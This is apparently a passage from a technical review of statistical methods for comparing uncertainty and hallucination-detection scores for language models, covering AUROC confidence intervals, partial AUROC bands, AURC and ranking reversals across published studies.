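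*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) shows how to estimate the correlation from the data without assuming any distribution. The method lists the share of correct answers that each wrong answer outranks, and the share of wrong answers that outrank each correct answer. In method A's order (W W W C C C C W W C), the wrong answers have shares of 1, 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct ones have 0.6 four times and then 1. Both lists average 0.68, the AUROC. The AUROC's variance is approximately the variance of the first list divided by $n_W$ plus the variance of the second divided by $n_C$. For two methods, the same formula estimates the covariance of their AUROCs if each variance is replaced by the covariance between their matching lists.

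On the company's 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, this gives a standard error of 0.056 for method A and 0.013 for method B. The planning formula would have given about 0.04 for both, because it doesn't account for curves with such odd shapes. The gap of 0.12 has an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.23, which only just excludes zero. Pairing hardly helps, because B's wrong answers all have the same share, so their shares can't vary with A's.

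The bootstrap needs less algebra. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test answers, with replacement, and recalculates AUROC. After one or two thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the 95% confidence interval. For a paired comparison, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the same sampled answers for both AUROCs and records the difference each time. When several answers come from one question, the evaluator should resample whole questions, because those answers aren't independent.

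*OpenHalDet* (2026) resamples wrong and correct answers separately, which keeps the number in each class fixed. For one detector, the resulting AUROC interval was 72.3% to 76.3% on TriviaQA but 51.2% to 66.9% on the smaller TruthfulQA. According to the paper, these intervals leave out the variation from generating the answers again, relabeling them or refitting the detector. The uncertainty about how a method would do in a new experiment is therefore larger than the intervals suggest.

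### Gaps in published results

Some gaps are so large that any sensible test would detect them. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports an AUROC interval of 0.847 to 0.879 for its method on 1,953 examples, while the best competing method on that set reached 0.649. The paper leaves two other competing methods out of its significance tests because they were run on only 1,376 of the examples.

Two methods' separate AUROC intervals can overlap even when the paired interval for their difference excludes zero, so overlap alone doesn't show that the methods are equally good. *OpenHalDet* warns against using its intervals as pairwise tests. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare a score based only on an answer's first token with other methods. The score's lead over one method was significant in all six combinations of model and question set, but its lead over a second was significant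 in only four, and over a third in only three.

*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of semantic entropy that allows for answers the model could have given but didn't. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7b, it scored 83.2 ± 2.2, against 81.7 ± 2.4 for ordinary semantic entropy. With 500 answers per test, a 95% interval should be about ±4 points at these values, so the printed margins look closer to one standard error. The 1.5-point lead is weak evidence on its own that the new version is better.

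Their main argument is that the new method wins consistently. Across 40 combinations of model and question set, it beat each rival often enough to pass a binomial test, which calculates how often a fair coin would do as well. (A fair coin gives 26 or more heads in 40 tosses only 4% of the time.) This is a good way to detect a small, steady advantage. But the ten models answered questions from the same four sets, and several are versions of one another, so the 40 results lack the independence that the test assumes.

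Counting wins without a significance test is much less convincing. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, trained a small network to predict how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. They say it outperformed sampling the answers for four of seven models on TriviaQA. Two of those leads were 0.6 and 1.2 points, smaller than the bootstrap standard deviation of each AUROC, which was about 1.6 points.

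When a test set is very small, the way AUROC is calculated can change which method ranks first. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a set of 30 long-text questions. One method ranked first, at 0.731, when AUROC was averaged over five parts of the data. When the predictions were pooled instead, that method fell to 0.688 and another ranked first, at 0.728.

Researchers can work out in advance how many answers they need. Hanley and McNeil calculate that methods tested on separate sets need 463 wrong and 463 correct answers each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The same formula gives about 3,000 of each for AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. A paired test needs about a fifth as many if the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8.

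### Ranking eleven methods

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues put an interval on the rank of each of eleven methods instead of comparing all 55 pairs. Readers mostly want to know which method is best. The methods were tested on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and three question sets, one of which had 7,405 questions. Each score was computed from ten sampled answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged a separate answer, generated with less randomness, against the reference.

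For each of the 15 combinations of model and question set, they computed every method's AUROC and its DeLong interval, and turned the interval into a bell curve. They then simulated 100 matches between each pair of methods, drawing a random value from each method's curve for each match and giving the win to the higher value. If both standard errors are 0.01, a method that leads by 0.001 wins about 53 of the 100 matches, and one that leads by 0.03 wins about 98. This avoids the weakness of the Elo ratings described earlier, which count every lead as a full win.

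A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the results gave each method a strength. In this model, a method with strength $s_1$ beats one with strength $s_2$ with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. Intervals around the strengths then gave intervals for the ranks.

| Method | What it measures | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral estimate | Number of meanings, from a similarity graph | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel language entropy | Entropy of a similarity graph | 1 to 3 |
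| Hybrid estimate (new) | Number of meanings, including unseen ones | 1 to 4 |
| Predictive entropy | Entropy that ignores meaning | 3 to 4 |
| Hybrid semantic entropy (new) | Semantic entropy adjusted for unseen meanings | 4 to 5 |
| Nearest-neighbor entropy | Similarity between pairs of answers | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy and three others | Observed meanings, with or without adjustment | 7 to 11 |

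Three methods have rank intervals that include first place, so the study does not identify a single best method. It does separate those three from semantic entropy, but it does not distinguish semantic entropy from a count of the meanings observed.

The rank intervals are probably less reliable than they look. McCabe and colleagues draw the two AUROCs in a match independently, although both methods scored the same answers, which makes the matches noisier than a paired comparison would. The number of matches is also arbitrary, and simulating 10,000 instead of 100 would narrow the intervals around the strengths without any new answers. A bootstrap that resampled the questions and re-ranked all eleven methods each time would avoid both problems.

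### Precision within a band

With 350 correct answers, the range of FPR up to 0.1 covers only the 35 most uncertain. The other 315 affect the partial AUROC only because their number helps determine where that range ends.

Suppose the scores of wrong and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.80. For 150 wrong and 350 correct answers, the average TPR in this band is about 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.045 and a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.39. The standard error is nearly twice that of the full AUROC, although the average TPR is much smaller. McClish's rescaling would turn the average TPR into 0.63 and its standard error into 0.024, which is about the same as the full AUROC's. However, the rescaled value is less precise relative to its distance from chance, which is only 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the full AUROC.

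Narrower bands are worse because they contain fewer answers. An FPR limit of 3.2% covers 11 of the 350 correct answers, and having 35 in the band would take about 1,100 correct answers. A band of TPRs above 0.9 has few wrong answers instead, with 15 of the 150, or 5 of the company's 50.

*Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on planning such studies, uses the bootstrap to test differences in partial AUROC, and Robin, Turck and colleagues (2014), in *Package ‘pROC’*, provide software that does this. For two methods, the procedure is:

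1. Resample the answers, using the same sample for both methods.
2. Find the band again in the new sample. For an FPR of up to 0.1, this means the most uncertain tenth of the resampled correct answers under each method.
3. Compute the measure for both methods and record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the original 35 answers in step 2 would make the interval too narrow, because it would leave out the uncertainty about which answers fall in the band. Each of the 35 is missing from about 37% of the resamples.

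For the concordant partial AUROC, both areas and both widths have to come from each resampled curve, because the TPR at the end of the band also changes from sample to sample. If method B's first risk group ends at an FPR of 0.2, for example, the vertical step in its curve falls inside the group in only about half of the resamples, so the group value jumps between about 0.67 and 0. This jump would be visible in a histogram of the resampled values but not in a single standard error.

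### Many groups and late choices

Comparing two methods by deep ROC analysis with three risk groups and three measures requires nine tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 37%. The measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

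*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared average token probability with asking a model whether its own answer was true, using five models, two question sets and two prompts. Thirteen of the 20 paired intervals for the difference in AUROC excluded zero, eight in favor of asking the model and five against. Phalod calls the intervals exploratory because they are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Correcting for 20 tests would make each interval about 50% wider, and only nine or ten would still exclude zero. These would include the intervals for the large gains on science questions, up to 0.33, but not those for Qwen-7B's gains of about 0.07 on TruthfulQA, the only clearly positive results on that question set.

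Choosing a band after looking at the curves causes the same problem, but readers can't see it because they are shown only one of the tests the researcher could have run. If two methods are equally good, a researcher who looks at ten separate bands and reports the best-looking one has up to a 40% chance of finding a "significant" difference. The reported interval would be correct only if the researcher had chosen that band without seeing the data.

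Researchers should therefore choose the band based on the intended use and write it down before looking at the curves. The mammogram study that Carrington and colleagues describe had a medical reason for using a band of high TPRs, so the significant difference found there is worth taking seriously. If the curves suggest a new band, researchers can test it on fresh answers. They can also split the existing answers and test the band on the second half, but half of 350 correct answers leaves only 17 or 18 in a band up to 0.1.

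Writing a prediction down beforehand doesn't help if a small test makes it easy to confirm. Mittal and Mittal predicted in advance that a simple word-overlap score would fall within the interval of at least one more complex method on at least half of the models. It did so on both models, but wider intervals make this easier. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher must first state the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the whole interval for the gap between them lies within that difference in either direction. *Ready to ROC?* asks researchers to specify that smallest difference, and the part of the curve they will study, before they have any data.

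### What to report

A sound report includes the numbers of wrong and correct answers for every model and question set, and how many fall inside the band. It gives the band and the reason for it, such as "FPR up to 3.2%, because reviewers can check 30 answers a day", and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the scores. It also gives the number of comparisons the researchers made and, for each one that supports a conclusion, the gap with a paired 95% interval.

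It also shows the full ROC curves, so readers can see whether the methods cross just outside the band. If the researchers also publish the score and label of every answer, a user with a different review capacity can calculate the gap and its interval for another band.

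## Does focusing on a band change which uncertainty method ranks first?

Methods A and B swap ranks when the measure covers only low FPRs, but that example uses curves chosen to cross. In the few language-model studies that report both AUROC and a low-FPR measure, the method with the highest AUROC usually also ranks first at low FPRs. When the top method changes, the leading methods have almost the same AUROC. Larger reversals happen further down the ranking.

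No studies appear to apply deep ROC analysis to the uncertainty scores of language models or report horizontal partial AUROC for them, although an appendix may contain such figures. The medical case studies are therefore the only worked results for risk groups.

### Partial AUROC on multiple-choice questions

*One Model, Two Precisions* (November 2026) makes the most direct comparison, reporting AUROC and partial AUROC for eleven scores on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. A copy of each model stored at 8-bit precision answered 4,199 test questions on science, general knowledge and common sense.

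The score that takes the least compute is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. The paper mainly proposes asking a cruder 6-bit copy the same question and measuring how much probability it gives to the original answer. An alternative is to shift the options by one position and ask the 8-bit copy again. The score is then either 1 minus the new probability of the original answer or whether the answer changed. Other scores combine several signals by logistic regression.

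The table shows six of the eleven. Partial AUROC covers FPRs up to 0.2, rescaled so that chance is 0.5.

| Score | 0.6B: AUROC | 0.6B: partial | 1.7B: AUROC | 1.7B: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals combined | 0.743 | 0.606 | 0.817 | 0.681 |
| Entropy and option order combined | 0.742 | 0.601 | 0.815 | 0.678 |
| Option order, probability | 0.732 | 0.603 | 0.809 | 0.670 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.559 | 0.766 | 0.627 |
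| Entropy | 0.682 | 0.556 | 0.767 | 0.619 |
| Option order, changed answer | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.638 |

The second row also uses two other measures of confidence. The same combination ranks first by both AUROC and partial AUROC on both models. Across all eleven scores, the two rankings correlate at about 0.93 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The second- and third-place scores swap on the smaller model, but their partial AUROCs differ by only 0.002.

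The clearest reversal is between entropy and a changed answer on the larger model. The changed answer ranks last of the eleven methods on AUROC, 0.062 below entropy (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). On partial AUROC it ranks fifth, ahead of entropy. Its rescaled partial AUROC corresponds to an average TPR of 0.35, compared with 0.31 for entropy. The paper gives no interval for this gap, but based on the numbers of right and wrong answers, the standard error should be about 0.015 to 0.02, so the reversal is probably real.

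This result depends on where the band ends, however. Whether the answer changed is a yes-or-no score, so its ROC curve has a single corner. Its AUROC and partial AUROC together imply that the corner is near an FPR of 0.155 and a TPR of 0.565, just inside the band. If the band ended at an FPR of 0.1, the average TPR would fall to about 0.18.

AUROC depends little on performance in this band. The area under the curve up to an FPR of 0.2 is about 0.07 for the changed answer and 0.06 for entropy. The rest of each AUROC comes from higher FPRs, where entropy still ranks answers but the changed answer provides no further ranking.

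We can't tell from the paper's AURCs which of these two scores is better. On the smaller model, the changed answer has a lower (better) AURC than entropy, 0.327 against 0.341. But the changed answer's other two values imply a corner that would give an AURC of about 0.40 if tied answers were in random order. The published value is probably too low because of how the software ordered the ties, which could happen if the easier questions came first in the file.

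### TPR when 10% of correct answers get a flag

TPR at a single FPR measures one point on the ROC curve, which is close to measuring a very narrow band. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) report TPR at an FPR of 10% alongside AUROC. They tested seven existing scores and a new combination of several scores on four models and three question sets.

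The combination starts with about 1,000 questions that the model tends to answer correctly. When a new question comes in, it computes the share of these questions that look at least as uncertain as the new one under each uncertainty score. It flags the new question if enough of these shares are small, with limits chosen to control the FPR.

Each question gets a single label, based on 20 answers from the model. On two of the datasets, a question counts as correct only if at least 18 of those answers share enough words with the reference. On HaluEval, the minimum is 16.

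The same method ranks first on both measures in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. Both exceptions are on HaluEval, where kernel semantic entropy (based on graded similarities between answers) narrowly beats the new combination on AUROC.

| Model, on HaluEval | Kernel: AUROC | Combination: AUROC | Kernel: TPR | Combination: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.889 | 0.887 | 69.9% | 71.7% |
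| DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 0.904 | 0.903 | 72.3% | 76.8% |

The AUROCs are practically tied, but with DeepSeek one method leads by 4.5 percentage points in TPR. Each of the two TPRs has a standard deviation of about 1 point over ten random choices of the 1,000 reference questions. This leaves out the variation from testing on other questions, but HaluEval has 10,000 questions, so the lead is probably real. Comparing TPRs at a low FPR therefore separates two methods that AUROC can't tell apart, rather than overturning a clear result.

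The new combined method wins so often that it could hide changes among the other methods. Without it, AUROC and TPR at 10% FPR give the same winner in seven of the twelve model-dataset pairs and different winners in four. In the remaining pair, two methods tie at 10% FPR. In the four pairs where the winner differs, the leading TPRs are within 0.6 points of each other, too close to pick a winner. Still, in one of them, Llama-2-13B on HaluEval, kernel semantic entropy leads a variant of ordinary semantic entropy by 3.6 points of AUROC, and that lead disappears at 10% FPR.

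Li and colleagues also ran three smaller tests. Lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between sampled answers, ranked first on both measures for two models on GSM8K's math problems. In the third test, with Qwen3-4B on CoQA, it had a lower AUROC than a score based on a similarity graph (0.809 against 0.819) but a higher TPR (58.1% against 56.4%). Those TPRs have standard deviations of 2 and 3 points, so this isn't a clear reversal.

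The large reversals are between lexical similarity and semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where lexical similarity has the higher AUROC but the lower TPR for all four models.

| Model, on TriviaQA | Lexical: AUROC | Semantic: AUROC | Lexical: TPR | Semantic: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.862 | 0.825 | 30.1% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.847 | 58.3% | 69.0% |
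| DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 0.889 | 0.873 | 60.3% | 75.4% |

A user who chose between these two scores by AUROC and then allowed 10% false alarms would pick the worse one every time, and with Mistral-7B that score would detect nothing.

Li and colleagues don't explain the zero. One possible cause is a large group of ties at the uncertain end. Suppose 12% of the correct questions and 75% of the wrong ones share the highest score, and all the others share a lower score. AUROC is 0.815, but any threshold that flags a question flags at least 12% of the correct ones, so the TPR is 0 when the limit is 10%. The result for Llama-2-13B fits this explanation. Its TPR has a standard deviation of 20 points over the ten runs, which is about what we would see if the TPR were 43% in seven runs and 0 in the other three. A software fault is also possible.

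Partial AUROC could hide such a problem, because interpolating through the ties would give an average TPR of 0.31 for FPRs up to 0.1.

### AURC looks at the other end of the ranking

More studies compare AUROC with AURC, the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over every level of coverage rather than a band of the ROC curve. AURC depends on the overall error rate, and it gives most weight to errors among the most certain answers, because they stay in the kept set at almost every coverage. An error that enters the kept set at coverage $c$ adds an amount roughly proportional to $\ln(1/c)$, so an error at 1% coverage counts more than six times as much as one at 50%. A band of low FPRs covers the most uncertain correct answers, so a method can improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other.

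A benchmark in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) contains an apparent reversal in ranking. With Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, BSDetector, which uses both repeated answers and the model's judgment of its own answer, ranks above perplexity on AUROC but below it on AURC.

| Score | AUROC | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | 0.723 | 0.739 |
| MARS (weighted token probabilities) | 0.717 | 0.699 |
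| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.702 |
| Stated probability | 0.577 | 0.693 |

The AUROCs of BSDetector and perplexity have printed margins of 0.006 and 0.008. If these are standard errors, as their size suggests, the 0.013 difference between the AUROCs is within the error. The AURC gap of 0.037 is several times its margin. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than a reversal, that the two methods are about equal on AUROC and perplexity is better for abstention.

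The model gets more than four fifths of these questions wrong, so a low AURC mostly requires ranking the few correct answers as most certain. Perplexity does this better than BSDetector: its area under the precision-recall curve, with correct answers as the positive class, is 0.351, compared with 0.290.

Stated probability has the best AURC of all 16 methods in this test despite an AUROC of only 0.577, but this comparison is doubtful. On GSM8K, most methods have an AURC of about 0.98, so the model must be right only about 2% of the time. Even a perfect ranking would then have an AURC of about 0.90. Ou and colleagues report lower values for stated probability (0.871) and P(True) (0.873), even though P(True) has an AUROC of 0.375 there, worse than chance. These two methods therefore can't have been scored on the same answers as the others. The prompts that ask for a self-assessment may have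 changed the model's answers and lowered its error rate, and the same may have happened on TriviaQA.

For each of the other three open models on TriviaQA, the same method ranks first on both measures. That method is P(True) for Qwen3-4B and a graph-based estimate of the number of meanings for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) argue that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable abstention when users demand a low error rate. They compared semantic entropy, average token probability and two trained probes. One probe predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct, and the other predicts whether semantic entropy will be high. They also combined the correctness probe with each of the other scores. They tested the methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion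 parameters and three question sets, two of them medical.

The method with the best AUROC also has the best excess AURC in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The five exceptions are below.

| Model and questions | Best AUROC | Best excess AURC | AUROC gap | Excess AURC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | Correctness probe + semantic entropy | Correctness probe + entropy probe | 0.009 | 0.019 |
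| Qwen, BioASQ | Correctness probe + semantic entropy | Correctness probe + token probability | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Ministral, BioASQ | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe + semantic entropy | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Llama, MedicalQA | Token probability | Semantic entropy | 0.002 | 0.015 |

None of these is an established reversal. Each test set has only about 150 questions, and the bootstrap standard deviations are 0.036 to 0.056 for the AUROCs and 0.023 to 0.037 for the excess AURCs. Every gap is smaller than one standard deviation of either value. Paired intervals would be narrower, but the paper doesn't report any.

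The main example is Ministral on BioASQ. Semantic entropy has the highest AUROC, but the error rate among the kept answers doesn't fall below 15% unless the system withholds nearly everything. Adding the correctness probe lowers the error rate. This is an important failure if it holds up, but a system that answers 20% of the test questions keeps only 30 answers, so an error rate of 15% means four or five mistakes.

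Phillips and colleagues also measured how closely a threshold tuned for a target error rate achieves that rate on new questions. They averaged the absolute difference between the target and actual error rates over targets from 5% to 30%. The method with the best AUROC also does best on this measure in only 4 of the 12 combinations. Much of this disagreement may be noise from tuning each threshold on about 150 questions.

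### One confidence cutoff can mean different FPRs

A fixed confidence cutoff can produce a more striking reversal. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,273 medical exam questions. These models choose among given options and return a probability for each option.

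Two of these models, Kev 4B and Solar Decide, have overlapping AUROC intervals, with AUROCs of 0.784 (95% interval 0.759 to 0.808) and 0.811 (0.782 to 0.840). Their error rates are clearly different, however, among answers with a stated probability of at least 0.90. Kev is wrong in 6 of 199 cases, or 3.0% (95% interval about 1.4 to 6.4%), and Solar in 110 of 1,017, or 10.8% (about 9.1 to 12.9%).

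The cutoff corresponds to a different FPR for each model, so it doesn't define a band. If we flag every answer below 0.90, Kev's FPR is 78% and Solar's is 14%. Kev keeps so few answers that a low error rate among them is much easier to achieve. If Solar's scores for correct and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, an FPR of 78% would leave about 5 errors among 240 answers, or 2%. This is only an estimate, but it shows that we can't conclude from the counts that Kev ranks its answers better than Solar at any shared FPR.

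The same point is clearer with two other models, Clef and Mercury Decide. Both have an AUROC of 0.865 and answer about 85% of the questions correctly. Above the cutoff, Clef is wrong 3.4% of the time and Mercury 7.4%. Clef's operating point has an FPR of 25% and a TPR of 86%, while Mercury's has an FPR of 11% and a TPR of 59%. A single smooth curve with an AUROC of 0.865 passes close to both points, so the models may rank their answers almost equally well. They mainly differ in how readily they state a probability of 0.90, which is a matter of calibration. Moving Mercury's cutoff would probably remove most of the difference.

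JEV stays at the top of the ranking here too. It ties with one other model for the highest AUROC, 0.901, and has the lowest error rate above the cutoff, 1.7%. Freyer and colleagues conclude that using the same threshold across models doesn't give the same error rate, as these operating points show.

### AUROC among equally confident answers

*One Model, Two Precisions* also divides the 0.6B model's questions into thirds by the entropy of its answers and computes an ordinary AUROC within each third.

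| Third of the questions | Error rate | Entropy | Disagreement with the 6-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 29.5% | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Middle | 56.2% | 0.551 | 0.580 |
| Least confident | 65.8% | 0.537 | 0.550 |

Across all questions, the two scores are practically equal, at 0.686 and 0.688. Entropy ranks higher in the most confident third and lower in the other two. Each value has a standard error of about 0.011, so only the gap in the middle third is likely to be more than chance.

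These thirds are not bands of the ROC curve either, because each AUROC omits pairs of answers from different thirds. The comparison is also biased against entropy, because entropy defines the thirds and so varies little within each of them, while the other score keeps more of its range. The result instead helps show whether a second score adds anything once entropy is known. The option-order score clearly does, since its AUROC among the most confident answers is 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy.

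### Which scores change places?

Focusing on a band should not change the order of methods that differ only in how well they separate wrong answers from correct ones. Suppose each method's scores for wrong and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Moving the curves further apart raises TPR at every FPR, so the ROC curves of two such methods can't cross, and AUROC and every band rank them the same way.

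The ranking can reverse when the scores of correct and wrong answers have different spreads. In the next table, the narrow method has equal spreads. For the wide method, the scores of wrong answers are spread twice as widely as those of correct ones, so some errors stand out clearly while others look as certain as correct answers.

| Method | AUROC | TPR at FPR 5% | TPR at FPR 10% | TPR at FPR 50% |
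|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.80 | 32% | 46% | 88% |
| Wide | 0.78 | 52% | 59% | 81% |

The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 26%. The narrow method has the higher AUROC, but the wide method is much better for anyone who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

Semantic entropy is exactly zero whenever all the sampled answers share a meaning, so there are often many ties at its lowest value. Phillips and colleagues plotted it for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA and found many answers at zero, both right and wrong. The correctness probe gave these tied answers different scores, which is why adding the probe can help.

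Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and an uncertainty score is zero for 60% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. It ranks all the other errors above every correct answer. Its AUROC is 0.895, and it catches 85% of errors without a false alarm, so it would do very well in a band of low FPRs. But 20% of the answers with a score of zero are wrong, and no threshold can bring the error rate among the kept answers down to 5%. A smoother score with an AUROC of 0.85, whose values for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, could keep about a fifth of the correct answers at that error rate, so it is better for strict abstention despite its lower AUROC.

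Correct answers with high uncertainty cause the opposite problem. A model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time, and its entropy is as high when the guess is right as when it is wrong. This could explain why entropy does so poorly in the low-FPR band on Qwen3-0.6B, where its average TPR is 0.20 and chance is 0.10. Such guesses matter less for a user who keeps only the most certain answers.

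Coarse scores can do better or worse in a band depending on where their few operating points fall. The changed-answer score does well up to an FPR of 0.2 because the only corner of its ROC curve is at 0.155. Lexical similarity may do badly up to an FPR of 0.1 because its first usable threshold lies just above that limit.

### Labels and question sets can matter more

Li and colleagues repeated their tests using a Llama model instead of word overlap to judge correctness. On both CoQA and TriviaQA, this changed the method with the highest AUROC from the new combination to the graph-based score for all four models. The graph-based score led by at most 0.003 on TriviaQA and by 0.016 to 0.021 on CoQA. With the word-overlap labels, switching from AUROC to TPR at a 10% FPR did not change the top method in any of these eight cases.

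The type of question matters at least as much. The graph-based score has an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on CoQA with the word-overlap labels, but 0.44 to 0.49 on GSM8K, where Li and colleagues used other models. They suggest that correct solutions to a math problem can differ in steps and wording, which makes the samples look inconsistent.

Even switching between two similar models can change which uncertainty method ranks first. On the easier science questions in *One Model, Two Precisions*, disagreement with the 6-bit copy beats entropy by 0.019 for the 0.6B model (95% interval 0.007 to 0.033) but loses to it by 0.016 for the 1.7B model (0.004 to 0.028). Both intervals exclude zero, and none of the changes of winner between AUROC and AURC has this much statistical support. A researcher who adds a low-FPR band but tests only one model, one question set and one way of labeling answers may therefore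 miss the changes that matter most to a user.
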